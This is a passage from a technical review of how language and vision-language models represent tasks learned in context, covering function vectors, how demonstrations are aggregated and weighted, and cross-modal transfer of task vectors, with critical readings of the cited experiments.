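Tasks with several steps or long answers add other difficulties. In Li and colleagues' tests, a single vector did poorly on counting tasks, which require the model to pick out the members of a category and then count them. The standard procedure injects the vector only once, before the first output token, so later tokens in a long answer can draw on it only through attention to that position. Todd and colleagues avoided this problem by adding the vector again at every generated token. The low scores that Tikhonov and colleagues found on thousands of instruction-based tasks could reflect answer length, the number of rules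 involved, or both.

If one task vector acts as one demonstration, several vectors should convey more. Dong and colleagues tested this in Llama-13B by comparing two setups, one with a different task vector injected at every arrow of a few-shot prompt and one with a vector injected only at the last arrow. The extra vectors raised accuracy on mixed-direction tasks from 60.4% to 61.8% with one demonstration in the prompt, and from 70.4% to 72.5% with four. On translation, they slightly lowered accuracy with one, two or three demonstrations and raised it only with four. Most of these differences are about as large as the variation between repeated trials.

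Adding demonstrations helped far more. With a vector at the last arrow in both cases, accuracy on the mixed-direction tasks rose from 50.7% with no demonstrations to 70.4% with four. The model apparently gets something from real examples that it doesn't get from more vectors of the same kind. Vectors with different functions may be more useful, which could explain why Adler and colleagues got better results in Gemma-2-2B by adding each head's vector at its own layer.

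### A fixed direction or a change that depends on the input

*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that related tasks share a small subspace and that each task corresponds to a position within it, rather than to a direction of its own as the phrase "task vector" can suggest. In the paper's regression model, every rule has the form w = Uβ, where U is a fixed set of r directions and β gives the task's coordinates. The main error in estimating the rule then depends on r, not on the much larger dimension of the inputs. Only the subspace as a whole is meaningful, because any rotation of the axes within it describes the same tasks equally well.

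Tang and colleagues tested the idea in Llama-3-8B, with prompts based on factual relations. They corrupted the prompts and restored only part of the residual stream from a clean run. Restoring a subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions, out of 4,096, recovered 78.8% of the lost accuracy. Restoring all the other dimensions recovered none, and restoring random subspaces of the same size recovered little. When they inserted the coordinates of another relation, the predictions shifted toward that relation.

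The zero for the other dimensions is less conclusive than it looks, because the small subspace still held its corrupted values in that test, and these may have overridden whatever the other dimensions contained. The count of about 70 dimensions is also a different quantity from the rank in Dong and colleagues' argument. The count describes how the vector varies across tasks, while the rank describes how the output varies across queries for a fixed vector.

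Later layers can adapt a fixed vector's effect to the query. The alternative is to make the injected change itself depend on the input. Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, tested such a change in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using three sets of 16 symbols (integers, letters and four-bit strings) and three operations (next, previous and mirror image). For each input x, the contrast between operations A and B is

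Δ(x) = h(B, x) − h(A, x)

where h is the hidden state just before the answer. Shan adds Δ(x) to the hidden state for a different symbol in another set. For instance, the contrast between "previous" and "next" for the integer 3 goes into a prompt that asks for the letter after "i". If the operation transfers, the model should shift from "j" toward "h". The contrast cannot succeed by carrying over the source answer, since 2 corresponds to the letter "c".

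Shan planned 36 combinations of prompt wording, pair of symbol sets and change of operation. Five passed in the first half of the experiment and three in the second, but only one passed in both. That combination changed "next" to "previous" between integers and letters, with fully spelled-out instructions. It passed again with different patching software, so the effect seems real in this case. The result is weak evidence that operations transfer in general, partly because the model was too inaccurate on the tasks for many combinations to reach the patching stage.

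The experiment also doesn't show whether the change needs to depend on the input. Shan compared each contrast with the contrast for a wrong operation and with random vectors of equal length, but not with the average contrast over all 16 inputs. A contrast measured at 3 that works at "i" must contain something useful for both symbols, and a single fixed direction might carry it.

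## How several examples combine, and how ambiguous ones are weighted

A function vector represents the task of a whole prompt, but the evidence for that task is spread across the examples, some of which are more informative than others. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) traces how Gemma-2 2B, an open model from 2024, combines the examples in two stages. In the lower layers, each example takes in information from the examples before it (contextualization). In the middle and upper layers, attention heads at the last delimiter gather the results (aggregation).

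### From separate examples to one vector

The simplest circuit has only the second stage. Information flows from each input to its own output, from each output to the last delimiter, and from the query to the last delimiter. Bakalova and colleagues call this the parallel circuit because no example affects any other.

To test whether it is enough, they blocked every other route. To block the route from "Paris" to "Tokyo", for example, they replaced the keys and values at "Paris" with ones from a prompt of random words, but only for the attention queries at "Tokyo", in every layer and head. Queries at all other positions still used the original keys and values. The random prompts kept the tabs and line breaks, so the model could still detect the list-of-pairs format. The table shows accuracy with ten demonstrations, on 100 test queries per task.

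| Task | Full model | Parallel circuit | With contextualization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 88% | 41% | 80% |
| Capitalization | 99% | 55% | 97% |
| Present to past tense | 99% | 93% | 94% |
| Person to sport | 91% | 80% | 87% |
| Copying | 100% | 96% | not needed |

For capitals, past tense and sports, the last column adds routes between neighboring examples, from input to input and from output to output. Capitalization needed routes between all pairs of outputs. The need for contextualization depends on the task, and it does not disappear in larger models. In Gemma-2 9B and 27B, the parallel circuit scored 16% and 34% on capitalization, while both full models scored 100%. On capitals, it scored 78% and 80%, much closer to the full models' scores of about 90%.

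Bakalova and colleagues then patched single routes to see what information they carry. When the last delimiter received other valid pairs, such as "Panama → Panama City", accuracy stayed high. When it received pairs of the right type with the wrong relation, such as "France → London", accuracy collapsed on four of the five tasks. The delimiter therefore collects information about the relation, and the particular words hardly matter. On the fifth task, naming an athlete's sport, mismatched pairs preserved more than 90% of the accuracy as long as they paired people with sports. This gives one mechanism for Min and colleagues' finding that random labels often reduce accuracy only slightly.

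The routes between examples mostly carry the type of the inputs and outputs (such as countries or capitalized words), and only sometimes the relation between them. Without this information, the model often copied the query or another word from the prompt. The heads that score highest on Todd and colleagues' causal measure mostly belong to the routes from the outputs to the last delimiter. So the function vector forms largely in the aggregation stage, after the examples have influenced one another.

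Contextualization also helps small transformers trained from scratch on linear regression. When Bakalova and colleagues blocked routes throughout training, shallow networks with only the parallel circuit did much worse than unrestricted ones. Letting outputs attend to earlier outputs closed most or all of the gap.

### More examples, more consistent vectors

If the last delimiter combines contributions from many examples, its state should depend less on any particular one as the prompt gets longer. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, measured this for two sets of five tasks, one on single letters and one on lists. For each pair of tasks t and t′ they computed

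(var_t + var_t′) / (2 ‖μ_t − μ_t′‖²)

Here μ_t is the average hidden state at the last delimiter over many prompts for task t, and var_t is the average squared distance of the individual states from μ_t. A low value means that vectors for the same task lie close together and those for different tasks lie far apart.

In Deepseek-Coder 7B, this ratio fell through the early layers, reached a minimum in the middle and rose again toward the output. Injecting the task vector worked best at the layer with the lowest ratio. The same U-shape appeared in Llama 3, Pythia and GPT-J, and in Mamba, which has no attention. Amber 6.7B did not show this pattern before training and developed it gradually.

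Adding demonstrations lowered the ratio in every layer. To explain why, Jiang and colleagues split the vector h from a prompt with K demonstrations into three parts:

h = μ(∞) + [μ(K) − μ(∞)] + [h − μ(K)]

μ(K) is the average vector after K demonstrations, and μ(∞) is the limit it approaches as K grows. The first bracket is the bias, the distance still to go from the model's default state toward the ideal vector for the task. The second is the deviation due to the particular examples and query. The size of the bias and the variance of the deviations both shrank roughly as 1/K, so going from two demonstrations to eight would cut each to about a quarter.

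The measurements are consistent with attention averaging over the examples, because the variance of an average of K independent contributions falls as 1/K. Jiang and colleagues prove that one layer of simplified attention gives the rates at which both the variance and the bias fall. The bias shrinks because each added example reduces the default state's share of the average.

The order of the examples matters, however, so the task vector can't be a plain average over them. Corrupting a late example hurt accuracy more than corrupting an early one. The damage was greatest at the delimiter of the next example and faded as further correct examples followed. To describe how a prompt produces its vector, we therefore need to know how much weight each example gets.

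### Isolating one example's contribution

Wang and colleagues estimated these weights. They used the function vector v of a single prompt instead of an average over many prompts. To isolate the contribution of example i, they masked attention so that the last delimiter could attend only to that example and the query. The FV heads' summed output under this mask is vᵢ. After repeating this for every example, they fitted

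v ≈ Σᵢ wᵢ vᵢ

Each weight wᵢ depends on the example's position in the prompt and is the same for every prompt in a batch. In Gemma-2 2B, the fitted sums had a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real vectors (1 means the same direction) and an R² of at least 0.875.

The separate contributions need not add up to the original vector, even though an attention head's output is by definition a weighted sum of values. The attention weights come from a softmax over the whole prompt, so masking most of the prompt changes them all. Masking can also change the attention query, which earlier layers compute partly from the examples. A good fit is even less certain when it has to use the same weights for every prompt.

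Wang and colleagues checked the fit with two controls. When they scrambled the dimensions of the contributions and randomly flipped their signs, the fit dropped to almost nothing. When they used contributions from different prompts for the same task, the cosine similarity was still often 0.80 to 0.85, and R² was 0.70 to 0.80. Much of the fit therefore comes from what all prompts for a task share, and a smaller part depends on the particular examples.

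The sum also works as a function vector. When it was computed from prompts with three or five examples, injecting it into prompts without demonstrations recovered most of the original vector's effect. The approximation was looser with 20 examples, where R² on country capitals was 0.84 in Gemma-2 2B and 0.69 in the 9B model. But the reconstructed vector in the 9B model triggered the task slightly more often than the original did, so the part that the sum misses may matter little for the task. All the examples in these sums demonstrate a single task, so the results don't show whether vectors for different tasks can be added.

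### When some examples fit two tasks

The pairs "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris" fit both "capital of" and "largest city in", whereas "Australia → Sydney" fits only the second. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, use this example to explain why some demonstrations identify a task better than others. One of their tests asked models to name the sport associated with a country. With eight ambiguous examples, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters scored 16%, and one with 235 billion scored only 20%. With eight examples that identified the task, they scored 56% and 60%. The two sets of examples may also have differed in other ways, so ambiguity may not explain the whole gap.

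A prompt can also contain a few examples that settle the task while the rest fit a rival task equally well. The model then has to give those few examples enough weight. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found that a rival task can take over when no example settles the task.

Bakalova and colleagues built mixed prompts with pairs such as "put → put", which fit both past tense and copying. When seven of the ten demonstrations were such pairs, the full model scored 95%. The parallel circuit scored 56%, down from 93% on ordinary past-tense prompts, mostly because it copied the query. Adding routes between neighboring examples raised its score to 68%, and a larger set of routes, including some through the delimiters, raised it to 90%. Passing information between examples therefore matters far more when many of them are ambiguous.

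Contextualization could help in two ways. Ambiguous examples that follow "go → went" could come to encode that the task is past tense. Or the ambiguous examples could change the unambiguous ones, giving them more influence on the result. To compare these explanations, Bakalova and colleagues replaced the keys and values that the last delimiter received from one kind of example. They took the replacements from prompts whose examples were all ambiguous or all unambiguous.

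| Examples patched | Source of the replacements | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 90% |
| Ambiguous | All-ambiguous prompt | 90% |
| Ambiguous | All-unambiguous prompt | 94% |
| Unambiguous | All-ambiguous prompt | 2% |
| Unambiguous | All-unambiguous prompt | 46% |

The second row counts against the first explanation, because ambiguous examples taken from prompts without any unambiguous ones worked just as well. The last row supports the second explanation, because accuracy fell by half when the replacements came from prompts without any ambiguous pairs, even though they still showed the past tense clearly. The patch changed keys and values together, so this result doesn't show whether the unambiguous examples normally attract more attention or convey something different.

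### How attention shifts toward the informative examples

Wang and colleagues measured the attention directly on five ambiguous tasks, with about two ambiguous examples for every unambiguous one. They compared the normal model with an "uncontextualized" version, in which the examples and the query cannot attend to one another. Attention still works within each example, and the last delimiter can still attend to everything before it.

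On ordinary tasks, the uncontextualized FV heads mostly favored recent examples, and contextualization spread their attention more evenly in long prompts. On ambiguous tasks, contextualization concentrated attention on the informative examples. In ten-shot past-tense prompts with three unambiguous examples, it raised the share of attention on those three from 32% to 61%. An even split would give them 30%, so in this case almost all of the preference came from contextualization.

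A toy calculation shows what the change does to the vector. Suppose each example contributes one number for identity and one for past tense. An ambiguous pair like "cut → cut" contributes (0.5, 0.5), and an unambiguous one like "go → went" contributes (0, 1). If we use the attention shares as weights, the sums are

- without contextualization: 0.68 × (0.5, 0.5) + 0.32 × (0, 1) = (0.34, 0.66)
- with contextualization: 0.39 × (0.5, 0.5) + 0.61 × (0, 1) ≈ (0.20, 0.80)

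Past tense has the larger sum in both cases, so this version doesn't explain why the parallel circuit so often copied the query. It would if ambiguous pairs favored copying, which is plausible because "cut → cut" looks more like repetition than grammar. With 0.8 for copying and 0.2 for past tense in each ambiguous pair, the sums become (0.54, 0.46) and (0.31, 0.69), so the same shift in attention now changes the answer from copying to past tense.

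The calculation also shows how averaging differs from Bayesian updating. The ambiguous example "cut → cut" left the probabilities unchanged in the earlier Bayesian example, but it dilutes the evidence from the other examples in an average whose weights add up to one. Giving ambiguous examples less weight reduces this dilution, and Wang and colleagues prove that this is optimal in a simplified one-layer transformer that has to distinguish two tasks. The best solution in their model ignores ambiguous examples completely whenever the prompt also contains an unambiguous one. Gemma-2 2B only partly ignores them, since they still receive 39% of the attention in the past-tense prompts.

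### What marks an example as informative?

On some tasks, FV heads favored unambiguous examples even in the uncontextualized model. Since examples can't interact in that model, the preference must come from something within each example. Wang and colleagues tested whether it came from the attention keys. They held the query at the last delimiter fixed and replaced the keys of ambiguous examples with keys from unambiguous examples in other prompts for the same task. The preference disappeared, and attention again depended mostly on position. Replacing the keys of unambiguous examples with keys from ambiguous ones had a similar effect. Testing both directions makes it less likely that a mismatch between the patched keys and the rest of the prompt caused the change.

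It is less clear that the keys encode ambiguity as such. In four of the five tasks, an ambiguous example is simply one whose output equals its input:

- "let → let" for past tense;
- "menu → menu" for English to French;
- "Jupiter → Jupiter" for capitalization;
- a character that is the same in simplified and traditional Chinese script.

A head that attended less to exact copies would produce the same pattern without measuring how informative an example is. The fifth task, English-to-Japanese translation, avoids this problem. Its ambiguous examples have outputs that are also correct in Chinese, such as "university → 大学".

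Contextualization had its weakest effect on this fifth task. Wang and colleagues measured how evenly attention was spread with normalized entropy,

H = −(Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log n

where pᵢ is example i's share of the attention among n examples. It equals 1 for an even spread and 0 when a single example gets everything. In ten-shot prompts, contextualization lowered it from 0.983 to 0.881 for past tense but only from 0.992 to 0.976 for Japanese. The evidence for selective attention is therefore strongest where the ambiguous examples are copies. Prompts that mix "cut → cut" with "go → go" would be a useful further test. There copying is the right task and every example is a copy, so a head would need some other cue to favor "go → go".

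The fitted weights wᵢ also shifted toward the unambiguous examples, but position accounts for part of the change. In five-shot past-tense prompts with unambiguous examples in second and fourth place, contextualization raised the second example's weight from 0.21 to 0.39 and the fourth's from 0.32 to 0.50. The second example also had the largest weight on several ordinary tasks, so its increase is weak evidence that the weights favor unambiguous examples. The fourth example's weight is stronger evidence, because it was only 0.28 on ordinary past-tense prompts.

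### Separating routing from content

Contextualization can improve a function vector by changing where the attention heads attend (routing) or what they pick up there (content). Queries and keys determine routing, and values determine content. Wang and colleagues separated the two in a 2×2 test that combined activations from the normal and uncontextualized models. Let F(r, c) be the accuracy of the resulting function vector when injected into prompts without demonstrations, where r is 1 if the queries and keys are contextualized and 0 if not, and c is defined the same way for the values.

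The effect of routing may depend on whether the content is already contextualized, so they average over both cases. This is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among its contributors:

φ_routing = ½[F(1,0) − F(0,0)] + ½[F(1,1) − F(0,1)]

φ_content = ½[F(0,1) − F(0,0)] + ½[F(1,1) − F(1,0)]

In an invented example, accuracy is 40% when neither routing nor content is contextualized, 60% when only routing is, 45% when only content is, and 70% when both are. Routing adds 20 points alone and 25 once content is contextualized, so its share is the average, 22.5 points. Content adds 5 points alone and 10 once routing is contextualized, so its share is 7.5 points. The two shares add up to the full gain of 30 points.

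Wang and colleagues applied this to six Gemma-2 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, varying the task, the number of examples and, on ambiguous tasks, the order. They counted a contribution if it reached 5 percentage points.

| Contribution of at least 5 points from | Ambiguous tasks | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Routing only | 93 | 25 |
| Content only | 3 | 5 |
| Both | 53 | 12 |
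| Neither | 31 | 48 |
| Total settings | 180 | 90 |

On ambiguous tasks, routing contributed in 146 of 180 settings and content in 56. On ordinary tasks, neither gave an appreciable gain in more than half of the settings, as expected when every example demonstrates the task equally well. The role of content varied considerably between models. It contributed in 22 of 30 ambiguous settings in Gemma-2 9B but only 3 of 30 in the 27B model. In some settings, contextualized values made the function vector worse. The main result, that contextualization helps mostly by redirecting attention, held in all six models.

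This also helps interpret Bakalova and colleagues' 46%. Keys from an all-unambiguous prompt were computed without any ambiguous examples to stand out from, so they may have received too little attention in a mixed prompt. The 2×2 test makes this explanation likely, but it measures the quality of an injected vector, not accuracy in the ordinary run that produced the 46%.

### Similarity to the query

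In a different account of ICL, attention gives more weight to the examples that most resemble the query. *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2024) proposes that attention queries and keys compute the similarity between the last position and each demonstration's label, while the values supply the label. The linear-attention formula of von Oswald and colleagues has the same structure.

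The two accounts predict different weights. Suppose the query is "sing" and the demonstrations are "ring → rang", "go → went" and "cut → cut". Retrieval by similarity would give the most weight to "ring → rang" because "ring" looks like "sing", and the ranking would change if the query were "shut". Weighting by informativeness would put both "ring → rang" and "go → went" above "cut → cut", whatever the query.

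To test for retrieval, Bakalova and colleagues replaced either the examples' keys or the attention query at the last delimiter with those from other prompts for the same task. Either change should disrupt a match between the query and similar examples, but accuracy barely changed on any of the five tasks. With ten demonstrations, accuracy on country capitals went from 80% to 81% under either replacement. This shows that the model doesn't need such a match on these tasks. It is weaker evidence that similarity has no effect on attention, because every example in an ordinary prompt demonstrates the same relation, so moving attention from one to another should make little difference to accuracy.

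Mixed prompts provide a stricter test because the result depends on which examples get the attention. Wang and colleagues replaced the attention query at the last delimiter with one from a run that had either a different query word or demonstrations of an unrelated task. Changing the query word mainly reduced the total attention on the examples, while changing the demonstrations shifted attention from the unambiguous examples toward the ambiguous ones and usually damaged the function vector more. So on most ambiguous tasks, the examples themselves largely determine which ones the heads attend to most.

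Capitalization was the exception, because changing the query word disrupted the preference for unambiguous examples, and harmed the function vector, more than replacing all the demonstrations did. Wang and colleagues conclude that the query itself helps resolve the ambiguity in this task. It could do so because a lowercase query resembles the unambiguous examples, which show the rule with lowercase inputs ("indigo → Indigo"), more than the ambiguous ones, which have capitalized inputs ("Jupiter → Jupiter"). The exception is also evidence that, on the other tasks, replacing the demonstrations didn't do more damage merely because it changes many more words than replacing the query. If that were the whole reason, capitalization should have shown the same pattern.

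The attention query doesn't seem to need a precise description of the task, either. In an exploratory test, Wang and colleagues took the query from prompts whose examples repeated the inputs, repeated the outputs or reversed the relation. In many cases, the resulting function vectors performed within a few points of the originals. The examples may only have to bring the query into roughly the right region to match the informative keys.

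Retrieval by similarity may still matter for other kinds of tasks. Yu and Ananiadou use labels such as "foo" and "bar", and with such labels a similar text is useful evidence about the right answer. An example's resemblance to the query matters much less for a relation the model already knows, such as country to capital.

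## One task representation for text, images and instructions

If the vector at the last delimiter encodes the relation between inputs and outputs, it shouldn't matter whether the prompt presents Italy as a word or as a picture of its flag. Luo and colleagues tested this in LLaVA-v1.5, Mantis-Fuyu and Idefics2, three vision-language models (VLMs) from 2023 and 2024 with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They conclude that VLMs map text examples, image examples and instructions for the same task to a shared representation.

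The six tasks map a country to its capital or currency, an animal to its Latin name or the word for its young, and a food to its color or flavor. Each task comes in three forms. For capitals, a text example is "Greece : Athens", an image example is the Greek flag followed by "Athens", and the instruction is "The capital city of the country:". Each task has 30 items for choosing the layer to patch and 100 for testing.

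### From words to a picture

Cross-modal patching takes a task vector from examples in one modality and injects it into a run on a query in another. With text examples and a picture as the query, it works as follows:

1. The model reads five text pairs, the last of which is, say, "Canada : Ottawa". The researcher saves the residual stream in a chosen layer at the delimiter between "Canada" and "Ottawa".
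2. The model gets the Italian flag and a delimiter, with no examples. The researcher replaces the state at this delimiter, in the same layer, with the saved one.
3. The remaining layers run as usual. The answer is correct if its first token exactly matches the label, here "Rome".

As in Hendel and colleagues' test with a dummy query, a state that held only the first run's answer would make the model answer "Ottawa" again. For the model to answer "Rome", the state must contain something that also works for a country shown only as a flag.

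Luo and colleagues compared this with an ordinary prompt containing both the text examples and the picture, and repeated both procedures with image examples. The table shows average accuracy on image queries across the six tasks.

| Method | LLaVA-v1.5 | Mantis-Fuyu | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Text examples in the prompt | 18% | 9% | 18% |
| Text examples, patched | 32% | 31% | 51% |
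| Image examples in the prompt | not possible | 18% | 43% |
| Image examples, patched | not possible | 20% | 31% |

Text examples in the prompt hardly helped, since always giving the most common answer among the examples would score 14%. The models often described the picture or repeated the input instead of continuing the pattern. Patching raised accuracy by 14 to 33 percentage points. The result also held when the researchers replaced the generic "Q:" and "A:" format with Idefics2's own chat format. Idefics2 then scored 15% with text examples in the prompt and 54% with patching.

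On average, text examples also seem more useful than image examples, even when the query is an image. In Idefics2, however, this advantage comes from a single task.

| Task | Most common answer | Image examples in the prompt | Text examples, patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0% | 71% | 61% |
| Country to currency | 12% | 57% | 40% |
| Animal to Latin name | 0% | 43% | 48% |
| Animal to young | 18% | 12% | 62% |
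| Food to color | 24% | 41% | 53% |
| Food to flavor | 31% | 35% | 39% |

Without the task on young animals, Idefics2 averages 49% with image examples in the prompt and 48% with the text vector. Text examples can therefore replace image examples in this model, but they are not clearly better. In Mantis-Fuyu, the text vector did better than both image methods on all six tasks, though by only one point on food colors.

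### How much of the gain is answer format?

The models score about zero without examples, probably because they start describing the picture and only the first token is scored. A vector could therefore produce a large gain merely by making them answer immediately with the right kind of word.

A good score on a task with few possible outputs is weak evidence that the vector carries a rule. In LLaVA, the text vector scored 31% on food flavors and 18% on young animals, exactly the same as always giving the most common answer. Vectors for the two food tasks also kept much of their effect when Luo and colleagues took them from late layers, where the state is close to a finished answer. The researchers suggest that a late vector is more likely to give a plausible result when there are few possible outputs.

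The capitals task is better evidence, because a fixed answer scores 0% on it and Idefics2 reached 61%. The model must have combined the vector with the flag it was shown. But it may not have needed the relation "capital of", since a vector that meant only "name a city" might also lead from the Italian flag to Rome. Todd and colleagues' imitation vector, which only favored the likely answers, had much of the original vector's effect on capitals. Luo and colleagues did not run a control like this, and in most of their tasks the kind of answer nearly determines the relation. A stricter test would use two relations with the same inputs and the same kind of output, such as a country's capital and its largest city. Given the Australian flag, the model should then answer "Canberra" with one text vector and "Sydney" with the other.

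The advantage over prompting nearly disappeared in a second test, based on VQAv2, a dataset of questions about photographs. Luo and colleagues chose three questions: what kind of food this is, what color the man's shirt is, and what the man is holding. They used detailed descriptions of photographs as the text inputs and left the question out of the examples, so the model had to infer it. Idefics2 scored 0% without examples, 63% with text examples in the prompt and 69% with the text vector. The vector was ahead by 3 to 8 points on each task, not much more than chance variation with 100 test images.

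All three answers are visible in the photograph, so the examples mainly have to show which feature to name and that one or two words are enough. An ordinary prompt apparently conveys nearly all of this when its text examples resemble descriptions of pictures. The large advantage of patching on the six main tasks may therefore depend on a prompt format that these models handle badly, a list of short names followed by a picture. With 30 long examples, patching still cut the time per run from 2.20 seconds to 0.20, not counting the time to compute the vector once.

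### Vectors from the underlying language model

Luo and colleagues also gave the same text examples to the two late-fusion models, LLaVA-v1.5 and Idefics2, and to the language models they are built on, Vicuna and Mistral. The average cosine similarity between task vectors was 0.95 for LLaVA and Vicuna, and 0.89 for Idefics2 and Mistral.

These numbers need a baseline, because mismatched vectors already had an average similarity of 0.58. Hidden states at the same delimiter presumably have a lot in common whatever the task. If we treat the 0.58 as a component that all the vectors share, the similarity of what remains is about

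(0.95 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.88 for LLaVA, and (0.89 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.74 for Idefics2.

On this rough estimate, training on images preserved most of the task-specific part of the vectors but changed it noticeably in Idefics2.

The language models' vectors also worked when patched into the VLMs on image queries. Accuracy was 37% in LLaVA and 52% in Idefics2, compared with 32% and 51% for the VLMs' own text vectors. A vector from a model that has never processed an image can therefore make a VLM perform a task on an image. In Idefics2, the differences were larger on some individual tasks, with accuracy rising from 40% to 58% on currencies and falling from 62% to 55% on young animals.

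This supports the idea that late-fusion models inherit their task representations from the language model. Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) provide related evidence in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*. They froze the image encoder and the language model and trained only the mapping between them. The language model's knowledge of categories, learned from text, carried over to objects in images. When the researchers paired images with counterfactual labels, the knowledge carried over only if the images within each category looked alike, so the transfer also depends on coherent visual input.

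Inheritance can't explain the transfer in Mantis-Fuyu, the early-fusion model, so joint training can evidently produce it as well.

### Vectors from instructions

Luo and colleagues also gave Idefics2 the bare instruction, without any examples, and patched the state from the end of it into runs on image queries. On average, this worked about as well as a vector from five text examples. The element-by-element average of the two vectors,

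v = ½ (v_instruction + v_examples),

did better still, with accuracy 18 points above that of the example vector alone, and it varied less from one set of examples to another. Luo and colleagues suggest that the instruction defines the task in general terms, while the examples clarify the output format. Averaging two noisy estimates also reduces noise whatever their source, however. Averaging the vectors from two separate sets of examples would show how much of the improvement comes from the instruction itself.

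For this comparison, the scoring ignored capitalization, which the instructions do not specify. In a separate test of typing errors, which apparently counted capitalization again, accuracy was 39% with correctly spelled instructions. One or two swaps of neighboring letters lowered this only to 37% and 35%, respectively, though accuracy on flavors fell from 29% to 8%. An instruction vector therefore seems to convey the task better than the exact form of the answer. When the researchers patched in an instruction that conflicted with the task in the prompt, Idefics2 attempted the new task in 36% to 65% of cases, depending on the kind of conflict. When the instruction was in the system prompt instead, it did so in 6% to 49% of cases.

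Instruction vectors help test the claim of a shared representation because an instruction contains no sample answers. Text and image examples have the same kind of text output, such as "Athens", so their vectors could be similar just because of the outputs. But the instruction for capitals names the kind of answer, so its vector could still represent only "name a city". *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) studies the relation between instructions and examples in text-only models.

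### From delimiter to task to answer

To see how the vector forms, Luo and colleagues ran Idefics2 on ordinary prompts with either text or image examples and applied the logit lens to the last delimiter at every layer. On the capitals task, the early layers usually gave "auf", the token that the colon decodes to in this model. The middle layers gave words such as "headquarters", and the last layers gave names of cities such as "Rome". They divide the layers into an input phase (roughly the first 50%), a task phase (the next 40%) and an answer phase (the last 10%). The proportions were similar for text and image examples.

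The boundaries are less certain than these figures suggest, because they come from a chart that compares the probabilities of only three tokens chosen in advance, such as "auf", "capital" and the correct answer. One of the three has to rank highest, even if the model considers all of them unlikely. We'd also expect to see the delimiter at the start and the answer at the end of any successful few-shot run, so only the middle phase is evidence of a task representation. The top tokens across the whole vocabulary are more informative about that phase than the chart is.

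At layer 18, the top token was the same for text and image examples on three tasks: "headquarters" for capitals, "currency" for currencies and "species" for Latin names. The other tasks matched less well. For flavors, text examples gave "flavor" and "taste", while image examples gave "yes", "none" and "anger". For food colors, both gave mainly color names, which are possible answers rather than a description of the task. The instruction for currencies gave almost only symbols that aren't words.

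The phases fit the patching results. Patching worked best at a layer near the middle of the network in LLaVA and Idefics2, and at a somewhat later layer in Mantis-Fuyu.

### What clustering shows

In a t-SNE plot of layer 23 of Idefics2, the task vectors clustered by task, with text and image examples mixed together, but the embeddings of the inputs in the same layer clustered by modality. Luo and colleagues infer that the model keeps text and images separate in the context and brings them together in the task vector.

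The plot shows that vectors for the same task tend to be neighbors, but not what they have in common. An obvious candidate is the kind of output. Bakalova and colleagues found that the last delimiter gets much of its information from the examples' outputs, which are words whether the inputs are text or images. Researchers also dispute whether VLMs learn much from the images in their demonstrations. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) cites several studies that attribute the models' performance mainly to text, prompt format or other cues in the context.

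The two food tasks complicate this explanation. Their outputs are different kinds of words ("orange" and "sweet"), yet their vectors did not separate well in the plot. Luo and colleagues suggest this is because a food's color and flavor are correlated. Shared inputs alone can't be the reason, because the two country tasks also share their inputs, as do the two animal tasks, and the vectors for each of these four tasks formed a separate group.

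It is unclear whether the overlap means that Idefics2 confuses the two food tasks. A t-SNE plot has only two dimensions, so it can hide a small difference that strongly affects the answer. The logit lens distinguished the tasks when the examples were text, though at a different layer. Accuracy doesn't resolve the question either, since the flavor vector scored only 8 points above the most common answer. Injecting the color vector and counting how often the model names a flavor would help. Frequent flavor answers would suggest a general representation of "property of this food", while rare ones would show that the plot had hidden a difference the model uses.

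The input embeddings for text and images can form separate groups in the plot and still share the same structure. This would happen if every image embedding differed from the matching text embedding by the same offset, because the concepts would be arranged identically within each group. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) tests for shared structure more directly by generating an image whose representation in a given layer matches that of a word such as "Jupiter". The images resembled the concept from the first layer on, so text and images can share a good deal of structure long before the task vector forms.

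### What transfer shows

Transfer is stronger evidence than clustering because it measures an effect on the output. But patching from text to images shows only that a vector from text examples works on an image query. Testing whether image examples produce an equivalent vector requires all four combinations of text or image examples with text or image queries. Luo and colleagues report average accuracy for each.

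| Examples → query | LLaVA-v1.5 | Mantis-Fuyu | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text → text | 59% | 34% | 65% |
| Text → image | 32% | 31% | 51% |
| Image → text | not possible | 25% | 42% |
| Image → image | not possible | 20% | 31% |

Text and image examples don't produce the same vector. In Idefics2, taking the vector from image examples instead of text examples lowers accuracy by 23 points on text queries and by 20 on image queries. "Invariant", the word Luo and colleagues use for the representation, is therefore too strong.

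On the other hand, image vectors worked better on text queries than on image queries in both models, which we wouldn't expect if each modality had its own kind of task vector. Using image examples instead of text also lowers accuracy by about the same amount for both kinds of query, as we'd expect if image examples produced a noisier version of the same vector. Luo and colleagues note that with image examples, the model has to recognize the flag before it can work out the relation. Wang and Li (2026), in *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, found that newer VLMs also learn less from image demonstrations than from equivalent text. On the young animals task, image examples gave only 4% accuracy on text queries, compared with 54% for text examples.

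Vectors that have the same effect may come from different parts of the network. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads and MLP neurons that matter most in five question-answering tasks, each with a text and an image version. In the counting task, for instance, the model received either a list of objects or a picture of them, followed by the same question. In Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B, the text and image versions shared on average only 18% of these components. After correction for chance, the overlap was close to zero where the model processes the list or picture, 12% where it processes the question, and 38% at the last token.

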